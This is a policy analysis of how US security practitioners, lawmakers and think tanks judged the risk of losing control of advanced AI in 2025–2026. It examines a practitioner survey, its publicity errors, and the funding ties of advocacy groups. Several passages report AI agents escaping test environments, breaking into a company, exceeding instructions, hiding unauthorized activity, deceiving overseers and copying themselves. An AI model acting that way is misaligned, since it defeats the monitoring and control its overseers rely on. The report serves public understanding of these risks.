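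Companies do not have to report anything yet. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's charter includes the question of whether the law should require them to. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account. Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act would create reporting duties, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Moran's bill would have required companies to report within seven days.

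Kupor gave the clearest public account of how the group thinks about control. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". Independent auditors might examine the companies, he said, and officials could check the results and pursue enforcement. He added that a company that believed it was releasing a product it could not control should take its existing legal duties seriously. This treats loss of control as a product liability problem, an approach that works when there are survivors who can sue and the company can pay. He also said there was "no magical kill switch", but he meant that an American slowdown would not stop other countries and was not discussing Lieu and Moran's bill.

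On November 5, the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton's group. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its founding memorandum directs prosecutors against misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. This narrow focus is natural because prosecutors need a defendant, and an AI system that acted on its own would not give them one. Also in November, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Stanley, who runs it, said its mission was to "ensure decisive military superiority across every domain", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

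On November 17 Senators Maria Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton about what they wanted from the Force. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the committee that has held the Hawley–Blumenthal bill since 2025, and Rounds is the Republican who first proposed the AGI committee. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, they urged him to launch a national effort against cyberattacks that use AI. They cited old flaws that AI had found in PHP, software on which millions of websites run, data breaches in Japan, and unauthorized AI agents that had got into bank customers' accounts. They also cited a security test in which Qwen, a Chinese model, had tried to connect to a server in China without permission, though they acknowledged that the finding did not establish deliberate malicious behavior.

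Cantwell and Rounds wanted a "grand challenge" in which the government, companies and the national laboratories would use AI to find and repair weaknesses in widely used software. They borrowed the idea from a proposal by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Their second priority was the risk that the agents doing the repairs might exceed their instructions, hide unauthorized activity or break into sensitive systems. The senators asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for secure testing environments, limits on what agents can reach, continuous monitoring and audits. Engineers worried about loss of control would want most of the same measures.

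In the letter, the senators described agents that disobey as a weakness in the nation's cybersecurity, alongside unpatched software and foreign hackers. They asked Clayton for a plan that would assign responsibilities to agencies, set milestones, and specify the money and legal authority required. The letter does not use the phrase "loss of control" or ask for a license, a mandatory test before release or an off switch.

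## How national security practitioners rate the risk, October 2025 to December 2026

Mark Beall, the Harris brothers and the analysts at RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology are a small group, so their testimony and papers cannot show whether others with security careers agree with them. Better evidence began to appear in October 2025. On October 14 the institute announced a survey of practitioners, and *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) lists a catastrophic loss of control among the subjects. Eight days later, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former national security adviser signed a call for a ban on superintelligence.

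### What Mullen and Rice signed

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. Its signatories include Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Both are named by CyberScoop and in a Future of Life Institute newsletter that counts almost 65,000 signatures.

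A ban is a much stronger remedy than the testing, plans and warning signs that Beall and the research institutes asked for. But the sentence was easier to sign than a bill would be, because it leaves out who would enforce the ban and what would happen if China ignored it.

The signatures also don't show which danger worried Mullen and Rice. A short paragraph printed with the sentence they signed lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security risks and human extinction, with loss of control among them. Mullen, a retired admiral, could have signed because he feared a Chinese superintelligence. The signatures do show that two people who had held some of the country's most senior security posts were willing to back a ban publicly.

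News coverage paid little attention to the former national security officials who signed the call for a ban on AI superintelligence. Nolan's (2025) Fortune story was headlined *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists Mullen first among the notable signatories, ahead of evangelical leaders and an adviser to the pope, evidently because the campaign thought a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs would impress people.

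### Whom the institute asked

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of 111 people, which sought views from more of the profession than the two signatories. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the Statement, paid for the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, helped design it.

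Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the military's first big AI program, wrote the foreword with Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology. They think the respondents' judgment is largely right, and they write that AI companies face more uncertainty about loss of control than they have publicly admitted. They advise the companies and the government to build the capacity to test AI systems instead of putting everything into the race for more capable ones. Shanahan's experience makes his endorsement of the warning significant, though he does not call for a ban.

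The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, and participants suggested other people to invite. The 111 people who finished could claim $150 for answering about 70 questions, which took 30 to 50 minutes. Sixteen of them answered in an interview. The institute collected the answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026, and promised to keep them confidential.

Eighty-seven percent of the respondents worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half of that group had served in the Defense Department, about a third in the State Department, and a third in the Executive Office of the President. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals. At the launch event, Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said that many respondents were still in government and that her organization had found such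 people very difficult to reach (quoted in Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

The group was also less typical of the profession in its experience with AI. Ninety-three percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their current jobs. Fifty-five percent gave technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, compared with 35 percent for defense and weapons and 16 percent for intelligence. An infantry colonel or CIA case officer who had never thought much about AI would probably not have been invited. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who think AI is an important policy issue.

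### One chance in three

The respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and 87 percent of those who answered said 10 percent or more. A quarter thought it at least 75 percent likely, while another quarter put the probability at 15 percent or less. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that the answers bunched toward both ends, so relatively few were near the median.

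The range is close to the one Gladstone AI heard from researchers at AI companies in 2025, although Gladstone's question assumed a superintelligence. Most of the survey's respondents expected very capable systems within the ten years anyway. Their median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035.

It is hard to know what event the respondents had in mind, because the published report omits the questionnaire and describes the event only as AI operating outside human control. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds "with no way to regain it". With that addition, it describes loss of control in the strict sense, while the report's wording would also cover an agent that briefly escapes its test environment.

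The other answers suggest that many respondents had the milder event in mind. Only 26 percent saw a 10 percent or greater chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. If the same people answered both questions, at least six in ten put the chance of AI escaping human control within a decade at 10 percent or more, but the chance of such a catastrophe before 2050 below 10 percent. The simpler explanation is that many of them were thinking of failures that people could contain, though someone could also hold both views if they thought an AI that nobody could ever bring back under control would probably be harmless.

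Selection affects the figures too. The institute chose whom to invite, and only 111 of the 350 people invited responded. If all 111 answered the control question, about 97 of them said 10 percent or more. The share among all 350 could then be anywhere from 28 percent, if the other 239 would all have given a lower figure, to 96 percent, if they would all have agreed with the 97. This rough calculation is not the institute's. The report does not give the number who answered this question. Questions with open answers were optional, and this seems to have been one of them.

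People who work in security are not necessarily good at forecasting. When asked when advanced AI would arrive, 17 respondents gave contradictory dates, for example by naming an earlier year for a 90 percent chance than for a 50 percent chance. Only their central estimates were kept. Respondents gave a single probability for loss of control, so those answers can't be checked for consistency in the same way.

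The survey therefore shows that dozens of people with serious government careers, speaking in confidence, consider the danger real, so Beall and Gladstone are not alone. It cannot establish that the median security official, or even the median official who deals with AI, puts the risk at one in three.

### Misuse still comes first

When the respondents ranked the threats that AI poses to US national security, 72 percent put adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Automated disinformation came next with 51 percent. Thirty-nine percent chose "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems," and the same share chose security flaws in the AI systems themselves.

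This order fits what Congress heard from most former officials, who talked far more about China and weapons than about AI that nobody could stop. It is also consistent with the answers on control, since a person can think that AI has a one in three chance of escaping control and still worry more about terrorists, who already exist. Gradually ceding agency is only the passive form of loss of control, so the percentage does not measure concern about a system that resists its operators. The survey also listed the answer options in the same order for every respondent, which may have favored those near the top.

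Respondents with a background in security may also be quicker than other specialists to see the potential for weaponization. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch event that she was surprised by how much they agreed about AI and biological weapons. She heard less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. Some respondents also had reservations, writing that designing a pathogen is easier than growing, storing and spreading it.

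The respondents cared more about control when they considered the military. Their leading concern, which 62 percent put in their top three, was that AI would speed up operations beyond what human commanders could follow. Ninety-six percent said that only people should make a decision to use nuclear weapons. When asked which kind of AI the country should develop first, only 10 percent chose general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, which are roughly what the leading AI companies are trying to build.

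None of this amounts to support for the ban that Mullen and Rice signed. Thirty-eight percent of respondents wanted to balance speed and safety, 32 percent leaned toward safety or strongly prioritized it, and 29 percent favored speed. They trusted testing and evaluation most, with about three-quarters rating it four or five out of five for effectiveness, and rated international coordination lowest. Their views on remedies were closest to Beall's request to Congress and Shanahan's advice in the foreword.

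### Risks above their own limits

The survey's most quoted result concerns the probability of catastrophe that respondents thought society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name one. Sixty-one percent estimated that the risk was at or above their own limit.

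Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so 61 percent means 34 people. About 25 of the 34 put the risk in a higher range than their limit. The other nine chose the same range for both, and some of them may still think the risk is acceptable, because each range covers many values. The remaining 22 or so of the 56 put the risk below their limit. The people who clearly thought the danger too great outnumbered those who clearly did not by about three.

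The body of the report gives the figure of 56, and the summary notes that the percentage applies to those who answered both questions. The institute's publicity left out this qualification, and other results changed in similar ways.

| Subject | Who answered | Result in the report | Later description by the institute or its guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outside human control within ten years | Number not published | Median probability of 33 percent | "33% expected that scenario" (press release); respondents "very confident" that it will happen (launch event) |
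| Risk of catastrophe compared with own limit | 56 people | 45 percent above, 16 percent in the same range, 39 percent below | A majority of national security experts see the risk at or above their tolerance (press release) |
| Rules for AI cyber risks | Cybersecurity section, 42 people | 93 percent chose some kind of standard; 26 percent chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors | 93 percent in favor of "mandatory regulations" (press release) |
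| AI and biological weapons | Chemical and biological section, 25 people | 33 percent said AI already adds meaningfully to the risk, and 37 percent said it will within two to three years | 70 percent said it already does (launch event) |

The press release misreported a median probability as a share of respondents. The figure could still be right by chance. At least a quarter of the respondents thought loss of control more likely than not, because a quarter said 75 percent or higher, and at most half did, because half said 33 percent or less. But the distribution does not support Mariami Tkeshelashvili's statement at the launch event that the respondents were very confident AI would escape human control. Most of these changes make the respondents sound more alarmed than they were, or more certain about what to do.

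The survey also bears on the institute's color-coded scale of warning signs, published seven months earlier, which assumes that signs would appear before a loss of control. Of those surveyed, 39 percent were confident that reliable signs would precede an AI system of human-level ability (AGI), 39 percent were skeptical, and 5 percent were very confident. Shanahan and Reiner write in the foreword that the experts cannot agree whether a loss of control would be visible in time. The published question was about warning of AGI, which is a different event, though people who doubt there would be warning of one would have reason to doubt it for the other.

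### After the July break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face and the similar incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute became public only after the survey closed on July 15, so respondents could not have known about them. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that the incidents had all happened after the survey closed, but the earliest of Anthropic's cases dated from April, and the attack on Hugging Face was over by July 13, according to OpenAI's technical report. Tkeshelashvili was sure that the news would have influenced the answers, which is very likely. The respondents had already seen the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in April, though, and several wrote that their forecasts had shortened in recent months. The results are best treated as a baseline from after the Mythos alarm but before the other incidents became public.

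In the optional section on cybersecurity, respondents were also asked about a situation close to what then happened. They rated their confidence that the people running an AI system could bring it back under control after it had gone beyond its intended limits. Nobody was highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 26 percent were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Another 48 percent said that it depended entirely on how the system was built. Only 42 people took that section, though the report's opening discussion attributes these answers to "respondents" in general.

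Not all security writers adopted the warning after the incidents. In The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026), Leah Siskind, a former deputy director of the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, blamed OpenAI. She wrote that someone at the company had reduced the models' safety limits for the test, and someone had designed the environment the models escaped from. In her view, AI executives talk about their models as though they were forces of nature, and warn of human extinction while "pressing down on the gas". She wanted stronger federal oversight. Siskind works for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, whose January statement to Congress had left out loss of control.

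Siskind's point about responsibility is sound, and it is useful to legislators, who can regulate a company but not a force of nature. But it does not remove the danger, because engineers make decisions before every industrial accident and can still be unable to stop it. Siskind accepts that the agents "went rogue". She and Beall disagree mainly about whom to blame, and both want the government to check what the companies are doing.

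Some people inside the security establishment had gone further before the incidents. In November 2025 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, described an AI acting independently of human control as a possible new class of threat, according to Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security* (2025). They said that deterrence assumes an adversary who perceives risks and responds to threats, and that a rogue AI would have no such incentives. Governments can threaten each other over their AI projects, as Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed, but they cannot threaten the AI itself. The researchers suggested that security institutions start planning for monitoring, containment and response. Their argument assumes that one system may come to combine capabilities that models have shown separately in studies, such as deceiving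 overseers and copying themselves.

Serving officials took a different line in public. In September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called AI a race that the United States must not lose, according to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a report in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava that relays Politico. Senator Richard Blumenthal answered that a runaway AI could harm the Pentagon as easily as any other organization. He said the department could be very good at assessing risks but had so far declined to take responsibility for this one. Meink was speaking for an administration that had made speed its policy, so his remarks are poor evidence of what his colleagues would say in confidence. The survey is better evidence because it included serving officials and kept their names confidential.

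### Rivals from the laboratories

The institute published its survey on September 2, 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, covered it the same day for Nextgov, a federal technology trade publication. Cybersecurity Dive, another trade publication, instead led its coverage with slow responses, weak legal frameworks and the government's dependence on industry expertise.

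About a week later Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic who had earlier worked for OpenAI, resigned and wrote on social media that both companies claimed to be deeply concerned while racing toward "superhuman systems that can hack anything". His warning reached a far wider audience. Charles (2026) reported it for the conservative site Townhall in *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030*, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) appeared the same day. The Hungarian report on the Air Force secretary also included a former Anthropic employee's estimate that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within ten years. On September 10 a reporter asked President Trump whether he was concerned about human extinction.

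Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* described the warnings that had built up over the summer. Their account begins with the break-in, followed by an open letter from computer scientists, Coxon's resignation, and Dario Amodei's essay calling for a global slowdown. That sequence includes no former security officials and omits the survey, which had come out less than two weeks earlier.

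The comparison is somewhat unfair to the officials. Coxon was a named person who had given up his job and had a simple message, while the survey reported a median of anonymous answers. Mullen and Rice make a better comparison because they gave their names, but they did so nine months before the incidents and competed for attention with a prince and many scientists. Warnings from inside the laboratories were not new either, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns by June 2025. The resignations drew more attention in 2026 because AI agents had by then broken into a real company, and because the departing employees' bosses were saying much the same.

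Dissent within the laboratories had also grown. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, current staff asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. The letter had over 1,000 signatories in the institute's report and more than 1,300 in Sanger and Volz's article. According to ACS's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*, they included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They wanted the option to "buy time". Sanger and Volz saw the letter as a deliberate echo of Albert Einstein's letter to Franklin Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Insiders had begun to make the nuclear comparison that Gladstone once needed to get a nonproliferation bureau's attention.

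Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, was the lead author of the 2019 proof about power-seeking that Gladstone cited to the State Department. In October 2026 he told an audience in India that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. NDTV also reported that he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three.

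### What the security background still added

Turner's one in three is the probability of human extinction, while the survey respondents' is the probability of AI operating outside human control. Most respondents put the chance that AI would cause extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, took a position somewhere between Turner's and theirs. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die.

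The practitioners and the insiders agreed that people might lose control of AI, but disagreed widely about what would follow. Neither group has a good record of judging this risk, because nothing like it has happened before. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), someone dismisses such estimates as a "gut feeling", and the same criticism applies to the respondents' estimates. People who resign over a danger are also bound to rate it higher than most. On the technical question of whether a future system could escape, an engineer who has worked with the models deserves more weight than a former diplomat.

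Speed of response was the gap in defending against AI threats that the most practitioners named, at 59 percent, and 48 percent named the legal and regulatory framework. In open answers they wrote that no institution has a procedure for acting on a warning sign, that senior officials lack technical knowledge, and that the government cannot check what AI companies tell it. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. These accounts come from people who have worked in the relevant offices, and they deserve more weight than the same people's forecasts about AI. Cybersecurity Dive was probably right to lead with them. The laboratory staff were asking Washington to help slow the technology down, and the survey is evidence that Washington was not equipped to do so.

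The practitioners' distance from the industry also helped their credibility. Many people, including some respondents, share Siskind's suspicion of companies that advertise the danger of their own products. These respondents accused companies of manipulating the definitions of AGI to attract investment. A retired general with no shares in an AI company is harder to accuse of this than Amodei is. Staff can answer the charge by quitting, but those who signed the open letter kept their jobs. Practitioners have their own interests too, since most of the respondents work on AI risks and opportunities for a living.

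Reporters still used security institutions for some purposes. When Axios explained how people might prevent a catastrophe, it used a RAND report with nine strategies for reducing the risk. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) told readers of Defense One, which covers the military, in November 2026 that superintelligence might arrive as early as 2027 and that AI could speed up its own development in a runaway loop, an idea confined to specialists when Gladstone wrote its first report.

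The former officials had lost ground as public advocates, though. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds sent a letter to the president's new task force. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), a news report on the letter, attributes the calls for a slowdown to Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. On December 1, a Washington conference on broadband and AI held a panel called "What Do We Have to Fear? AI and Catastrophic Risk". The speakers came from Comcast, OpenAI, the AI developer Reflection AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, according to *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026).

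Trump gave both kinds of messenger the same answer. He told the reporter who asked about extinction that he had no such concerns and worried instead about failing to win the AI race. Beall had heard much the same from members of the House committee 15 months earlier, when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of an AI agent escaping from a test.

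## Who pays the messengers

*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that senior figures in the Trump administration turned against effective altruism in the week after Trump told a reporter he was not worried about human extinction. By November, a White House memo had accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Former officials who warn about AI seem able to reply that they come from the Pentagon or the State Department and have no ties to the movement. How well that reply holds up depends on which organizations they now work for and what counts as a tie.

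### Money, membership and agreement

Critics tend to treat three different ties to effective altruism as one. An organization may take money from the movement's donors, its people may belong to the movement, or it may agree that people could lose control of advanced AI. Any of these can exist without the others. A foundation can pay an analyst who has never met an effective altruist, and a weapons scientist on a government salary can worry about rogue AI.

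Membership is the hardest to establish, because the movement has no leader and many people who share its ideas avoid the name. One man at its New York conference told AFP that the movement was "values-based" and "not an identity-based movement".

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation by the Stanford Review, a partisan student paper, mixes different kinds of ties. It connected the organizers of the July 2026 open letter to effective altruism through grants, an old account on the movement's online forum, and a donation to a political committee that money from Anthropic had also reached. The grants are real evidence of a financial tie, but the forum account is weak evidence of membership, and the donation shows only that two donors supported the same committee.

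| Organization | Money from the movement's donors or AI safety campaigners | Personal ties to the movement | Warns of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI | None known | Edouard Harris was active on LessWrong and once collaborated with MIRI; he denies being an effective altruist | Yes, as one of two main dangers |
| AI Policy Network | No public donor list known | One staff member co-founded an effective altruist research group; none known for Beall | Yes, in its lobbying filings |
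| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $3 million grant from Open Philanthropy | None known for Carson | As part of a broad agenda |
| RAND | At least $27 million from Open Philanthropy since 2023 | Several, including its president | Some analysts do, as one danger among several |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The Future of Life Institute paid for its 2026 survey | None known | Yes |

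### Gladstone AI and Beall's political committee

The State Department paid Gladstone AI $250,000 for its 2024 report. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the firm had taken no outside funding and was not affiliated with any organization that had a vested interest in the outcome. Readers have to take his word for this, since private companies do not have to publish their accounts or customer lists.

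Critics of the report mostly criticized its ideas and its authors' associations. TheStreet quoted Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist, who had said that people who predict AI doom were "all endowed and funded by the tech billionaires". That charge does not fit this report, which the State Department paid for.

Mark Beall's next job was at Americans for AI Safety, which he launched on the day Gladstone published the report. He called it the first AI safety super PAC, a type of committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. His co-founder was Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party. Beall said they had secured "initial investments" and planned to raise millions. When VentureBeat asked whether he would approach effective altruist organizations, he said he wanted as big a coalition as possible and named no donors. Super PACs have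 to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so its filings would be a better source on its funding than the interview.

Jeremie Harris said that Gladstone had no part in the committee or the timing of its launch. But recruiting a partner and investors takes time, so Beall was probably preparing a campaign for AI legislation while his firm was finishing what Harris called neutral technical analysis. This was a conflict of interest, but a mild one, because the report's recommendations were public and Beall was open about his new job. He told VentureBeat that with the report done, "the real work begins".

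His current employer, the AI Policy Network, is harder to assess. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*, drawn from lobbying filings, describes a social welfare nonprofit that lobbies on risks including "uncontrolled superintelligence". It hired the firm Skyline Capitol and reported $130,000 across four filings. Such filings identify the client and the lobbyists, and a nonprofit of this kind does not have to disclose its donors publicly. Peter Wildeford, who also works there, co-founded Rethink Priorities, which received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* calls Rethink Priorities an effective altruism-linked think tank. Wildeford's personal tie to it does not show who funds the network.

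Beall also has a page on the Institute for Security and Technology's website. Three of the five organizations therefore have some connection with him, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they were unconnected.

### Carson's two organizations

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Brad Carson leads, voluntarily publishes its donors' names. When the group was new, his co-founder Eric Gastfriend, a telehealth entrepreneur, told Semafor that he was funding all of it himself. Open Philanthropy later gave it $3 million over two years, a grant that the funder's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* lists under potential risks from advanced AI. The group now lists as donors Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and several individuals, including Carson and his wife. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November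 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

The group refuses corporate and foreign money and says its donors have no part in running it. But Carson also helps lead Public First, a political operation that supports candidates who favor AI regulation, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, took $20 million from Anthropic in 2026. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, and a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had given nothing more, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic therefore gave a quarter of the total, which contradicts The Stanford Review's claim that the company is the main funder.

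The other three-quarters are the bigger problem for judging Carson's independence. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized Public First Action for hiding its donors behind its nonprofit status while its supporters demand openness from AI companies. Anthropic's gift also creates an ordinary conflict of interest, since a large developer may find strict rules easier to meet than its smaller rivals do. As far as the public record shows, none of this money went to Americans for Responsible Innovation, but congressional aides who meet Carson are dealing with the leader of both groups.

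### RAND and Biden's executive order

Most of RAND's money comes from government. *How We Are Funded* lists the State Department bureau that hired Gladstone among RAND's many federal clients. RAND promises that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever sponsors it. Philanthropy also helps fund its work on AI. On RAND's website, the division that contains Joel Predd's center on the geopolitics of AGI thanks funders including Coefficient Giving, Longview, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The website does not break the money down by center.

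Open Philanthropy gave RAND $27 million in five gifts, to spend at the discretion of Jason Matheny, RAND's president since July 2022. The first was $5.5 million in April 2023 for a technology policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records $10.5 million more that October. Another $2.5 million followed in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024), and then $6 million for the center described in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records the last gift, $2.5 million in May 2025, partly for a new center on China.

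In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND researchers had been key influences on President Biden's October executive order on AI, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Politico described Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, as "well-known effective altruists" who had worked together in the Biden White House. *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, a VentureBeat article, recounts Politico's report and adds that the five people who wrote a RAND paper on protecting model weights, including Matheny and Alstott, had strong connections to effective altruism.

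RAND did not deny the money or the help. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND conducts research and shares it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Sella Nevo, who ran the RAND center that published the paper on weights, told VentureBeat that he found Politico's tone conspiratorial, because advising officials "is literally what we do". He said that neither he nor his center had known about the order, and that its rules on securing weights repeated promises companies had made to the White House months before the paper came out. He conceded that the center's work might have indirectly influenced other parts of the order. On the personal ties, he said that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with experience in the field had probably met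 some.

Nevo's answer covers his own center but not his colleagues. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about them in September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing Politico, he wrote that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which made developers report on their most powerful models. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it. That overlap would prove little by itself, but there was also reporting that people at RAND had supplied text.

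Cruz overreached in other places. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He also wrote that Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors. But VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end in December 2023, nine months before the letter.

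The trust seat was nevertheless the most serious conflict of interest. In the autumn of 2023 the head of RAND helped oversee a leading AI company while his staff helped the White House write rules for such companies. Anthropic described the trustees as financially disinterested, which removes the suspicion of personal profit but not of divided loyalty. Moskovitz did have a financial interest. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, he invested in Anthropic in 2021, and he and his wife moved the stake, worth about $500 million by late 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

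The order of events suggests that the gifts did not change what RAND told the White House. Matheny had already run the intelligence community's advanced research agency, founded a security center at Georgetown, and led White House policy on technology and national security, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). He and Alstott had both worked for that White House, so they hardly needed a grant to get its attention. The money paid for more researchers and fellows to work alongside people who already held these views.

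Cruz also attacked RAND for taking federal money, citing its Homeland Security contracts for misinformation research as evidence that it had joined a censorship campaign. Jeremie Harris offered a government contract as proof of neutrality, but the other party can see such a contract as partisan.

### The sponsor of the survey

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues state in their acknowledgments that the Institute for Security and Technology ran its survey "with support from and in partnership with" the Future of Life Institute. They thank the funder and Hamza Chaudhry. Two of the four authors came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which The Stanford Review says gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The four say that they alone are responsible for the analysis and that the Institute for Security and Technology's supporters do not determine its conclusions.

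A partner can influence a survey by helping decide what to ask, even without changing the answers. According to the foreword, the project aimed from the beginning to learn how officials weigh the risk of losing control of AI against its benefits. That is close to the question the Future of Life Institute was campaigning on. The number of respondents does not correct for who was invited, although according to the foreword it kept the sample from leaning too far either way.

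Still, the authors published findings that were awkward for the sponsor, such as respondents' low trust in international coordination, which a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need. The errors in the publicity mostly favored the sponsor's position, but there is no evidence that the sponsor asked for them. Enthusiastic staff can make such errors on their own, though an institute that partners with a campaigner should expect readers to wonder about the sponsor's influence.

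### The case that the label is borrowed

Donors have a reason to fund people whom legislators trust. If a warning from an effective altruist counts for little in Congress, the same warning from a former official is worth paying for, and listeners will assume that he formed his view in government. The critics can find some support for this in the donors' own words. Open Philanthropy said it made its first gift to RAND partly because it was impressed by Matheny's work in intelligence and at the White House. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grants on AI governance, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes*, on the movement's forum, that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-center groups working on catastrophic AI risk, but that he had found only a few worth funding despite years of searching.

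The officials' service is real, as their defenders usually reply. Carson was the Army's second-ranking civilian years before Open Philanthropy gave him anything, and Beall held his Pentagon post before he did any advocacy. The more reasonable complaint is about selection. A donor who picks people who already agree with him never has to tell them what to write, so a statement that funders did not set the findings can be true even though the funders still decide who gets heard.

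Settling that would require knowing what security professionals think when nobody has picked them for their views. The survey comes closest, though its sample favored people who work on AI. Most former officials who testified before Congress did not mention loss of control, which fits the idea that the messengers were selected for their views, but their hearings were mainly about China.

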